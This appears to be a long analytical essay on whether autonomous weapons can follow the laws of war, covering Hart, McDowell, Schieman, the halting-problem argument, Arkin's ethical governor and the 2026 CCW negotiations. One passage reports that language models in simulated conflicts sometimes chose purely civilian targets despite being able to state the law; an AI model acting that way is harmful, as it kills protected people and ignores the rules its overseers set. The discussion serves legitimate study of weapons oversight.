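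The second reason is worse for a programmer, because research that could fill a gap in knowledge can't uncover a decision that nobody made. The states that drafted *Additional Protocol I* in 1977 required attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, and they had in mind attackers who might die while they waited. They can't have settled how long a robot must wait if the enemy can destroy it without killing anyone.

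A drafter can close such questions by picking a few features of the plain cases and making them decisive, whatever else is true. This makes the rule predictable, but it settles future cases, in Hart's words, "in advance, but also in the dark". Arkin's team did this when they turned the protection of cultural property into a test of whether a target is near a landmark.

Hart complained that legal theorists tend either to ignore or to exaggerate the indeterminacy of rules, which he thought varied from one area of conduct to another. A rule against killing works well because very little outweighs a death, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to describe. Taking care on the road is harder to reduce to a rule. Stopping to look for traffic is usually sensible, but it may not be when the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. So many circumstances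 can matter that the law requires only reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards what that meant.

The laws of war include both specific rules and open-ended standards. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians resembles Hart's rule against killing, and a programmer can write it down as long as something else determines who is a civilian. "Excessive", "feasible" and "reasonable" are standards like due care. Hart's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Arkin's table of acceptable harm than to a ban on shooting people who have surrendered.

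Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected to an earlier version of Hart's example, a ban on vehicles in a park, arguing that even cases that seem clear may not be. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but whether the ban should cover it depends on the ban's purpose. Similarly, a detector could correctly identify an old tank on a plinth in a town square with very high certainty, but a robot that fired at it would destroy a war memorial, unless someone had added a rule exempting tanks on plinths.

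### From moral codes to autonomous weapons

The philosopher John McDowell made a similar claim about morality in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thinks that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on the paper, explains why he thinks people resist this. If morality were a code, anyone who couldn't resolve a hard case would have failed to work out what the principles implied, so no case would really be hard, but McDowell thinks some are.

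McDowell appeals to what an unprejudiced reader would find plausible, which isn't a proof. The paper *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" or "mechanical" ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. But philosophers who like rules concede much of McDowell's point. John Stuart Mill thought that any set of rules of conduct would need exceptions. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences, accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination, sensitivity and attention to detail.

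The larger problem is that McDowell is writing about virtue, and the laws of war require much less than virtue. They allow a soldier to shoot an enemy conscript who is asleep in his tent. Many people would find that wrong, but a governor that allowed the shot would have applied the law correctly. McDowell's claim applies to the governor only where the law relies on a moral outlook, as it does with the word "excessive".

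In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used McDowell's claim in an argument about weapons:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

They wanted an objection that would apply to all future machines, however much the technology improved. They leave open what judgment requires instead of a code, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or an ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They only need it to be something that a computer can't have. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that formal rules could reproduce people's intuitive know-how.

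Purves and his colleagues' conclusion doesn't show that a weapon without moral judgment would do worse than a soldier. They accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about facts, such as overlooking someone in a room, and fewer in carrying out a decision, such as firing too late. Suppose soldiers make moral errors in 1% of attacks and errors of fact or execution in another 9%, while the machine's rates are 4% and 2%. Then 6% of the machine's attacks would be wrongful, compared with 10% of the soldiers'. They answer mainly that an attacker must act for the right reasons, which is a separate objection from one about accuracy. They also allow that a weapon might be so much better than soldiers that this would outweigh their objection.

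Another weakness of the argument is that "codifiable" can mean two things. In a broad sense, anything a computer can do is codifiable, because a program does it. The first premise is true in that sense, but the second then needs far more support than McDowell gives it, because even an enormous table of answers would count as a code. A camera with a million black-or-white pixels can produce 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different images, a number with about 301,000 digits. If the right decision depended only on the image, a table could in principle list the decision for each image, though nobody could ever write the table.

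McDowell was using "code" in a much narrower sense, to mean something a person could draw up. The second premise is plausible in that sense, but the first is then doubtful, because a machine can acquire an ability that nobody wrote down. Programmers can train a neural network to sort cases by giving it examples. The network is a program, so it is a code in the broad sense, but nobody had to state the principles it ended up with. The same would be true of an exact simulation of a human brain, if anyone ever built one.

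### What following the law demands

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), of the US military academy at West Point, asks what lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) would have to be able to do to follow the law. He leaves open what machines can do in principle. He thinks people underestimate the difficulty of following rules because they do it so easily themselves.

The law contains several kinds of rule, and a machine would have to handle all of them. A household order to rinse a dish and put it in the dishwasher specifies a condition and an act, and its force depends on who gives it. The chess rule about castling allows a move and matters only to people who want to play chess. Some rules are so concrete that understanding them requires knowing how to apply them, while others, such as "treat people with respect", cover countless situations. Most people notice these differences without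 effort, but a programmer has to represent them. Arkin's prototype represents only prohibitions and obligations.

The vagueness of the words in the rules is a more serious difficulty. Article 57's duty to take "all reasonable precautions" could be very restrictive or require almost nothing, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Schieman cites research by Igor Grossmann and colleagues which suggests that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, so the meaning may differ between communities. He has met the same problem as a parent. When he tells his son not to hit people, he means something like never hitting anyone who isn't hurting him. He could add "unless it is strictly necessary", but that phrase is as vague as the words a programmer would be trying to remove.

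Laws also depend on one another, which Schieman calls the problem of global reasoning. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally taken this to ban assassination in wartime, as a US Army manual of 1956 does, but a reader couldn't tell that from the text alone. Rules can conflict, too. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgency wars, according to Schieman, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles even when they seemed to be providing life-saving care. Without an emblem, the vehicles weren't prohibited targets, and the enemy had often used such vehicles to collect weapons and intelligence after a fight. But the purpose of protecting ambulances is to get help to the wounded, and shooting at an unmarked one defeats that purpose.

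Suppose Arkin's governor has a prohibition on attacking marked ambulances and an obligation to attack vehicles that collect weapons. Men load two wounded fighters and three rifles into an unmarked van. Only the obligation applies, so the governor allows the shot if the expected civilian harm is low enough. But the wounded men may be *hors de combat*, and the law would then protect them even without an emblem. A lawyer might therefore add a prohibition on attacking any vehicle that carries wounded people. The governor would then block the shot, but the enemy could protect a van full of rifles by putting a bandaged man in it. Whoever revises the rules again must decide how much danger to the wounded to accept in order to stop the rifles, which neither the treaty nor the orders specify.

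Schieman doesn't think these problems are insoluble. Some hardly affect a governor. It doesn't need a theory of where laws get their authority, and lawyers can settle the meaning of "treacherously" before a mission and tell the programmer. The van case is harder because people may not think of the conflict until the van arrives.

### Machines that learn from examples

A learned model might cope with the van without a rule for it, but examples also have an open texture. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly, or put the hat under the seat. He usually gets it right because he already knows roughly what adults care about. A network trained only on footage of lawful attacks would lack that background. It might learn to hold fire near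 children, or it might learn to hold fire near school buses because children were often beside them in the footage.

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan expects problems with every usual way of programming ethics. Strictly defined principles make a machine behave mechanically, in ways most people would reject, while loosely defined ones give it loopholes. A machine that learns from human behaviour will probably reproduce human failures, and may magnify them. Arvan is still hopeful, because he thinks that people solve the problem by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating over what their principles mean, and that machines could do this more reliably than people.

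Schieman disputes the idea that learning makes written rules unnecessary. He thinks a model trained on lawful actions wouldn't learn that intentionally attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn "something closely resembling that law", such as that attacking civilians is wrong other things being equal, and he sees a vast moral difference between the two. Nobody could be confident which one the network had learned, because nobody can read the rule off it. He adds that such networks do well on cases like those in their training data but do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

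Schieman, writing soon after the release of ChatGPT, suspected that learned systems would be adequate only for very narrow tasks. Language models have since weakened this point, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored highly for legal compliance in the WARBENCH tests. But the models in the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* sometimes chose purely civilian targets.

Schieman blamed the lack of an explicit representation of the law, but that doesn't seem to be the cause here. Any of these models can produce the legal rule against deliberately attacking civilians when asked, yet they didn't always follow it. So Schieman was probably right that what guided their choices only resembled the law, but wrong about why. The same is true of many soldiers, who, as Schieman says, usually understand the laws of war even when they break them.

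Testing can show that a model rarely attacks civilians, but not that it never will. Suppose a model gets through 3,000 independent test cases without attacking a civilian. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 5%

The testers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, at least for cases like those in the test. An army that relied on the model for 100,000 decisions might still attack nearly a hundred civilians. A stored prohibition would stop those attacks whenever the target had the correct label, which is a reason to use learned models and stored rules together.

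### The undecidability argument

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use a theorem to challenge the governor's prospects. They describe a situation in which one of two actions is clearly right and all the relevant information is available, and prove that no program can always recognise the right action.

In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot has to inspect the code. If some input would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working, the robot should keep the engineer in custody. Otherwise it should release her. In their military version, drones land on convoys of driverless cars and inspect the autopilots. The drones must use deadly force if and only if a terrorist has tampered with the code.

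The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program A could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then build a program A′ that takes the code of any program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when given its own code. If A outputs yes, A′ runs forever, and if A outputs no, A′ stops. Now suppose A′ is given its own code. If A′ stops, then A must have output yes, so A′ runs forever. If A′ runs forever, then A must have output no, so A′ stops. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

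The engineer can hide this problem in her switch's software by having it run some program B for as many steps as the input has digits. The software sends the trolley at the workers only if B stops within those steps. The software always finishes quickly, but to know whether any input could send the trolley at the workers, the robot would have to know whether B ever stops.

Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, and they admit that such cases may be rare and artificial. The theorem also applies only if inputs can be arbitrarily long. If the switch accepted only inputs of 100 binary digits, a robot could in principle try all of them, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Limiting the input length therefore makes the theorem inapplicable without making the inspection practical.

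Refusing by default is more useful. Suppose the drone tries one input after another and holds fire until it finds one that triggers the malicious code. It will never fire on a convoy whose software is clean. It can never prove that the software is clean, but it doesn't need to prove that to hold fire. Given unlimited time, it will also detect every malicious autopilot, because each trial run finishes and a trigger exists somewhere on the list. But a malicious convoy may crash before the drone finds the trigger.

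Englert and colleagues oppose developing autonomous weapons, but they recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This is consistent with their theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program. A manufacturer only has to prove something about its own program, which it can design to make the proof possible. But someone still has to write the specification. An engineer could prove that a governor never allows an attack on anything labelled as a hospital. To prove that it never allows excessive harm, the engineer would first have to define "excessive", and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is possible.

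### What a veto needs

Arkin's governor can only block attacks, so it doesn't need to reproduce the law in full. Let L be the set of lawful shots and S the set of shots that the governor allows. Hart and Schieman give good reasons to think that nobody can write rules that pick out exactly L. But the governor complies with the law as long as

S ⊆ L

which means that every shot it allows is lawful. It may block any number of other lawful shots. An empty S satisfies the condition, since a robot that never fires makes no unlawful attacks. A programmer therefore needs to find an S that is large enough to be useful and simple enough to write down. Hart's plain cases are the obvious place to look, such as an incoming missile over open sea. Arvan's complaint about mechanical behaviour also matters less here, because what this machine does mechanically is hold fire.

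The prototype only partly works this way. Its mission orders list permitted targets, but very broadly, as in "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and it relies on prohibitions to remove the unlawful cases. It can therefore permit an unlawful shot that nobody thought to prohibit. A safer governor would permit only narrow classes of shot that someone had good reason to think were always lawful.

Even a narrow class can have exceptions, such as the tank on its plinth. If McDowell is right, any useful class will have some. Missing an exception to a permission is more dangerous than missing an exception to a prohibition, because the robot wrongly kills someone instead of wrongly sparing a target. How often exceptions occur depends mostly on where the robot is. The same rule permitting fire at tanks could be very reliable on an empty plain and unreliable in a town with a war memorial and a tank museum.

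The objection therefore defeats a hand-written rule set meant to give the right answer wherever an army uses it, but not a hand-written veto used where clear cases are common and someone has checked for unusual ones. It also doesn't show that a learned model must do worse than a soldier, because a learned model doesn't depend on anyone having written out the law. But an army that relied on a learned model would lose much of the appeal of Arkin's design, which was that a commander could read the rule that had blocked a shot and dispute it.

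## Must a person decide, even if the machine gets the answer right?

If engineers solved every problem described so far, the robot outside the village house would correctly identify the man with the rifle as a farmer. It would also match the best military lawyer's judgment on whether guarding his cousin makes him a target, and on whether the three children's deaths would be excessive. Someone who holds the authority objection still wouldn't let it fire, because they believe a person must make the decision to kill. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office told reporters in August 2026 that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being", above all the decision to take a life, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). This view needs an argument, and lawyers and philosophers have offered several, which don't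 all rule out the same weapons.

### A duty to deliberate

Even if programmers one day built a machine that made life-and-death decisions well enough, Asaro argues, whether it ought to make them would remain a moral question. His own answer starts from the laws of war. As he reads them, they require combatants to consider the loss of life and property that each course of action might cause, rather than prescribing a calculation with a correct result. If a robot fires where a conscientious officer would have fired, the result is the same, but nobody has considered those losses. Asaro applies this to both distinction and proportionality. Distinction, he argues, requires attackers to think about the lives that might be lost as well as sort people into fighters and civilians. In proportionality, the values of those lives and of the military objective aren't fixed in advance, because people partly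 set them by judging.

Asaro supports this with a comparison to courts. Judges, juries and lawyers keep checking whether an abstract rule fits the case, and due process is the right to question the rule and its application before people who can understand the challenge. He calls human judgment "constitutive" of justice, meaning that it is part of what justice is and not just a way of getting good verdicts. Similarly, a pollster who predicted every election perfectly still couldn't elect anyone, because a candidate wins by getting votes. If lawful killing requires human judgment in the way that winning an election requires votes, a machine can't meet that requirement by being accurate.

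But the comparison with courts is strained. A defendant can answer the charge, whereas the laws of war let a sniper kill an enemy soldier who doesn't know anyone is watching. The treaty text also supports Asaro only in part. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people, but it doesn't require them to consider each target just before the weapon fires. Asaro describes the requirement of human judgment as implicit in the law. He wants a treaty to make it explicit, so that every use of lethal force would require an informed and considered human decision. He would leave room to debate borderline cases such as missile defences.

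Asaro's standard also applies to human operators. Someone who approves a stream of targets on a screen meets it only with training, good information, time to deliberate and responsibility for the outcome. Without these, he writes, the operator may be no better than an automaton.

If a machine did become better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would have it advise them. A governor suits this role because it can only block shots. An army could fit one to a weapon that a person fires, so that a shot went ahead only if both the person and the software allowed it. If the person wrongly approved 5% of unlawful shots, the governor wrongly allowed 2%, and their errors were independent, only 0.1% of unlawful shots would get past both. Real errors would overlap, and people who trust the software may stop checking. Still, requiring a person's approval usually needn't increase civilian deaths.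 The authority objection can conflict with saving lives mainly in cases such as when jamming has cut the link to an operator, or when an attack on a clinic comes too fast for anyone to approve a defence.

### Decisions that officials may not make in advance

In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), the lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti apply public law, the law on how officials may use their powers, to autonomous weapons. An official who has discretion is generally supposed to exercise it, and may not decide all future cases in advance and then refuse to reconsider. Lieblich and Benvenisti hold that a state exercises this kind of power over the individuals it may kill, including foreigners, so its agents must stay willing to consider each case. An autonomous weapon acts within limits that people set before they knew the case. On this argument, its use is unlawful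 even if every shot would comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality.

An English case helps show how much such a duty rules out. In the 1960s the Board of Trade could give companies grants towards new equipment, and its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords decided in 1970 that the Board could have this policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

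So making a rule in advance isn't necessarily a breach. A commander who accepts up to two civilian deaths for any enemy tank in his sector is doing something like what the Board did. Whether that is a breach depends on whether anything can reopen his decision when a tank turns up in a crowded market. If the weapon sends him its damage estimate and waits for an answer, the decision stays open. A governor out of contact with him can respond only to facts that its constraints cover.

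Taken strictly, though, the argument would rule out much of ordinary warfare. With any weapon, there is a point after which the attacker can't change the decision, and for a long-range missile that can't receive new instructions, that point may come an hour before impact. Few people think this makes such missiles unlawful. The objection must therefore be that autonomous weapons act too long after the decision, or that too much can change in between, which makes it a matter of degree. This also brings the argument closer to the accuracy objection, since the main reason to keep a decision open is that new facts might change the right answer. If a robot responded to every new fact as a good officer would, the remaining complaint would be that the farmer is entitled to an official's attention. That complaint is more plausible where an army governs the village than where two fleets are fighting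 at sea.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser add a moral argument to their claim that moral judgment can't be codified. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but never sees the harm he does to people as a reason not to do it. They expect most of us to be uneasy about sending him to war even if he makes no mistakes. An autonomous weapon resembles him because it can't respond to moral reasons either. Some sociopaths get past an army's screening, but the philosophers distinguish failing to keep out a few from adopting a policy of deploying many.

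Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace the concern with a soldier's intentions back to Augustine. They add that, on the most plausible accounts, acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. They also see a weakness in the argument, since a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, such as hatred or revenge. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines. The sociopath example is also doubtful evidence, because part of the unease about him surely comes from expecting him to do something terrible eventually, and telling readers that he won't may not remove that unease.

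Purves and his colleagues accept that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, a consequence many people will find odd. On their view, only the discriminating mine would choose whom to kill, and it wouldn't choose for the right reasons. But they allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection, so they don't conclude that armies should stick to ordinary mines.

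If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and robots 60, someone who insists on soldiers accepts 40 more deaths so that the killers can act for the right reasons. Purves and his colleagues don't say how many extra deaths would be too many. Asaro, by contrast, says no level of performance could make a machine an acceptable replacement for a person when a state decides about someone's rights.

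Skerker and colleagues try to avoid the problem of soldiers' motives with what they call a martial contract. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can reason morally and understand what a life is worth. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so a commander can't transfer his permission to kill to it. The contract requires only that soldiers be able to reason morally, not that they do it well. But Skerker and colleagues leave aside the harder case of conscripts, who never volunteered, and they present the theory as an explanation of why people find killer robots grotesque, not as an argument that would convert a sceptic. The theory also doesn't cover civilians, who are most critics' main concern, because they aren't parties to a contract between combatants.

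### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes to Arkin that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than most critics admit, and that none of the usual criticisms shows such weapons to be inherently incapable of distinction. His own objection draws on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war an attacker must relate to his enemy as a person and attack him because of what makes him a legitimate target. Sparrow argues that a robot can't do this. Skerker and colleagues quote his complaint that using one "treats our enemy like vermin".

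Sparrow himself points out that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's means of killing, the commander can have the proper attitude towards the enemy, as he can when he launches a missile. In that case, whether using robots shows disrespect depends on convention. Some acts are disrespectful mainly because of what people take them to express. Spitting on a dead soldier doesn't injure him, for example, but most people would still condemn it. Sparrow thinks that what an army expresses by using robots matters enough to support a ban.

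Skerker and colleagues aren't persuaded, and argue that weapons many people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot needn't do. They also doubt that Sparrow can prove his point with surveys of public feeling. But if respect is partly conventional, surveys are relevant, because an act's meaning depends on how people understand it. Most respondents to Arkin's own survey opposed letting robots take human life, which would then be some evidence for Sparrow. An objection that rests partly on convention could fade, though, as people got used to the weapons.

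### The governor's owner

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the name "governor" hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, since a runaway engine could wreck his factory. An army that puts a governor in its robot wants to restrain the robot but also to win, and sometimes it can't do both.

Matthias explained this in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. An impartial moral program would occasionally favour the enemy, and the military can't be expected to want that. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and a few programmers turn them into code that neither the public nor the enemy can read, although the enemy has a strong interest in how the machine will treat him. Matthias thinks independent outsiders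 should build the moral module, under democratic control.

His example in the interview is less convincing. He quotes two rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict, which appear in Arkin's book. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, and the other makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they fly within enemy territory. Matthias reads the second as covering civilian airliners and concludes that the rules contradict each other. Arkin's governor would resolve this conflict easily because its prohibitions override its obligations, so an airliner would be in danger only if the robot failed to recognise it as civilian.

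Matthias also argues that Arkin's design leaves out conscience and dissent. Watt's governor corrects deviations from a set speed, and Arkin's corrects deviations from stored rules, but a soldier can decide that the rules are wrong. The governor can refuse an order only on grounds that its owner installed. The Israeli decision to risk up to 20 civilians per strike shows why this might matter. The public learned the details largely because soldiers and officials talked to reporters. If the limit had been programmed into a fleet of robots, far fewer people would have needed to know about it. But conscience didn't stop the strikes, and soldiers can also defy rules that protect civilians, which a working governor won't do. Matthias grants that machines have one advantage here, since reprogramming one reliably prevents it from repeating a particular error, while five years in prison may not improve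 a criminal.

The conflict of interest is a reason not to let an army write and inspect its own governor, and outside engineers and lawyers could do at least some of that work. Unlike Asaro's argument, this concern doesn't show that a person must make each decision.

### Commanders who decide at launch

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon takes the decision away from people. In a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that people who speak of a machine "deciding" to kill treat it too much like a human being. People program the weapon and determine what kinds of people and objects it will attack. He finds precedents in the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and in "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place where enemies may be hiding without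 knowing who is there.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics can object to a machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgment without believing that machines decide as people do. They point out that Heller admits nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will attack. The CAPTOR was built for a narrow task, but the weapons that most worry critics would use AI to identify targets from much broader criteria. And a soldier who fires into a hedge understands what it means to kill whoever is behind it.

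Heller's reply works better the more a commander knows about what the weapon will meet. A commander who mines a closed stretch of sea against enemy submarines has made a decision that fits the eventual target quite well. If he sends a robot into a town to attack anyone who scores above 0.95 as a fighter, he has adopted a policy towards people he knows nothing about, some of whom may be civilians. He is responsible for what he did in both cases, but he can fairly claim to have considered the target only in the first.

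MacIntosh compares deploying a robot with deploying a soldier. Either way, a commander hands a task to an agent he won't directly control, and law and morality already have ways to regulate that. Asaro answers that a commander may pass his authority only to another responsible person, whom he must then supervise. A robot can't stand trial for killing a prisoner, as a private could.

MacIntosh makes a more ambitious argument that the rule of law, often cited against autonomous weapons, can support their use. The rule of law requires principles to be applied impartially for everyone's benefit, but human officials are biased, weak-willed and prone to exhaustion. Programmers can work without time pressure, while colleagues, overseers and interest groups check for bias. He imagines an outside power that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use donated weapons for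 revenge. Sending autonomous weapons it had programmed itself might spare more lives and make a lasting peace more likely. Like soldiers, police officers and judges, a robot would have to perform only its own limited role, not master the whole of morality.

MacIntosh recognises that this may assume the wrong picture of law. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally and without exception, so machines could take over much of it. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing argument about what the rules should be and whether they fit the case, so machines could take over only the nearly mechanical parts, such as parking enforcement. Asaro clearly holds the second view, but the laws of war mix specific rules with open-ended standards, so they partly fit both. MacIntosh also admits that understanding the law includes knowing that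 one should sometimes break it. Even on the rote conception, then, a robot might need to be capable of the dissent that Matthias finds missing from Arkin's governor.

Heller also complains that critics compare machines with an idealised human. He argues that real people are irrational in combat, and that when it comes to complying with the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He criticises the authority objection because it would forbid autonomous weapons even if they led to fewer civilian deaths.

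Schwarz and Renic answer that the critics' argument doesn't depend on people being good. The laws of war were made for flawed human beings who nonetheless understand what a violent death is. This seems right but incomplete. Someone can believe that juries should decide criminal trials while knowing that juries make mistakes. But anyone who takes the same view of war has to accept Heller's point that insisting on a human decision leads to worse outcomes, at least when a machine would do better and no person could take part in time.

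They also turn the charge of idealisation against Heller, who they say compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Their example of a real system is AI that nominates targets for people to approve, at up to 80 an hour, which allows 45 seconds for each. This shows that the technology can make killing faster without making it more careful, but it fits the authority objection poorly, because a person approves every target. Matthias goes further and calls the human in the loop a diversion. He describes a robot that detects a muzzle flash and shoots back at the same spot, which would be pointless if a person had to think first.

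### What binds states in December 2026

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The general laws of war bind states in their use of these weapons, as with any others. These laws place duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks but leave open how specific the human decision must be. The Irish Times described binding international standards written for autonomous weapons as virtually non-existent.

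In the United States, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require anyone to approve each target. A commander's judgment at launch could therefore be enough, which fits Heller's view much better than Asaro's. Senior officials must also review many proposed autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. The directive binds the department's staff but not other countries, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally.

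The Red Cross wants stricter rules, which so far are only proposals. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went to the experts who discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. It urged them to keep a requirement of human judgment and control that was already in their draft, along with practical measures for carrying it out. It also proposed two additions:

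- a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people
- a limit on all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars

The second addition would exclude a civilian bus that an army had borrowed to carry troops, because the bus might be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck. Together, the two additions would keep a robot from attacking the farmer or his cousin, however good its governor was. The ICRC's reasons are mostly about accuracy and misuse. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. But it also wants humans, not machines, to govern warfare. Its president told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon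 should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It still referred to control and human judgment, but according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that these references created no new legal standards and didn't require constant direct human control. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

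At the review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold, who is scathing about the outcome, writes that at about two in the morning the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covered the weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss diplomat who presided called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. States will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after the two years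 of drafting, and because the convention works by consensus, any one of them can block a binding one.

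## How reliable is the human judgment that the laws of war depend on?

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, and the ICRC wants a treaty to preserve it. How much human judgment protects civilians depends on how well people judge. Arkin thinks they fail often enough for a robot to improve on them, and his main evidence is a survey of American troops in Iraq. A later experiment tested whether officers and academic experts agree on what the law allows when they have time to think and are not under fire.

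### What American troops in Iraq told the Army

In the late summer of 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. These teams mainly study stress and morale, but this one also asked about battlefield ethics because the commander of the American-led coalition there had requested it.

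About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants. As Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains, this meant stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin, who calls the findings disturbing, also lists these:

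| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for damaging property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

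The published figures from the survey don't entirely agree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% as the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's list implies 55%. It also reports that 13% of soldiers had damaged property, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 10% for all kinds of mistreatment.

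The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) repeated the previous year's ethics questions and discussed their weaknesses. Nobody had validated the questions, so there were no norms for interpreting the answers. Both surveys concentrated on combat units and did not choose respondents at random, so the percentages don't describe the whole force. This matters less for Arkin, since armed robots would mostly replace troops in combat units. *MHAT V* also warns that attitudes predict behaviour only weakly, so a soldier who says noncombatants deserve no respect may still treat them correctly.

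The answers about conduct could understate or overstate misconduct. Some soldiers presumably hid what they had done, even though the survey was anonymous. But the questions about breaking the rules of engagement concerned "members of my unit", so a whole platoon could report the same incident. At the press briefing on the results, the Army's acting surgeon general said that troops with bad thoughts had not acted on them, although she had just told reporters that 10% admitted mistreatment. She may have been thinking of the survey's questions about torture, which asked for opinions.

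The largest gap for Arkin's purposes is that none of the questions about conduct was about unlawfully shooting a civilian, which a governor is supposed to prevent. The closest question was whether members of the unit ignored the rules of engagement, and 6% of soldiers said yes. A robot that replaced a soldier wouldn't kick anyone, whether or not it had a governor.

Nor do the percentages give an error rate that an engineer could compare with a machine's. Suppose each soldier dealt with civilians 200 times, and 10% of soldiers mistreated someone at least once. If every encounter carried the same independent risk p, then

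1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.10

so p is about 0.0005, or one encounter in 1,900. With 20 encounters per soldier, it would be about one in 190. The survey supports both rates equally well.

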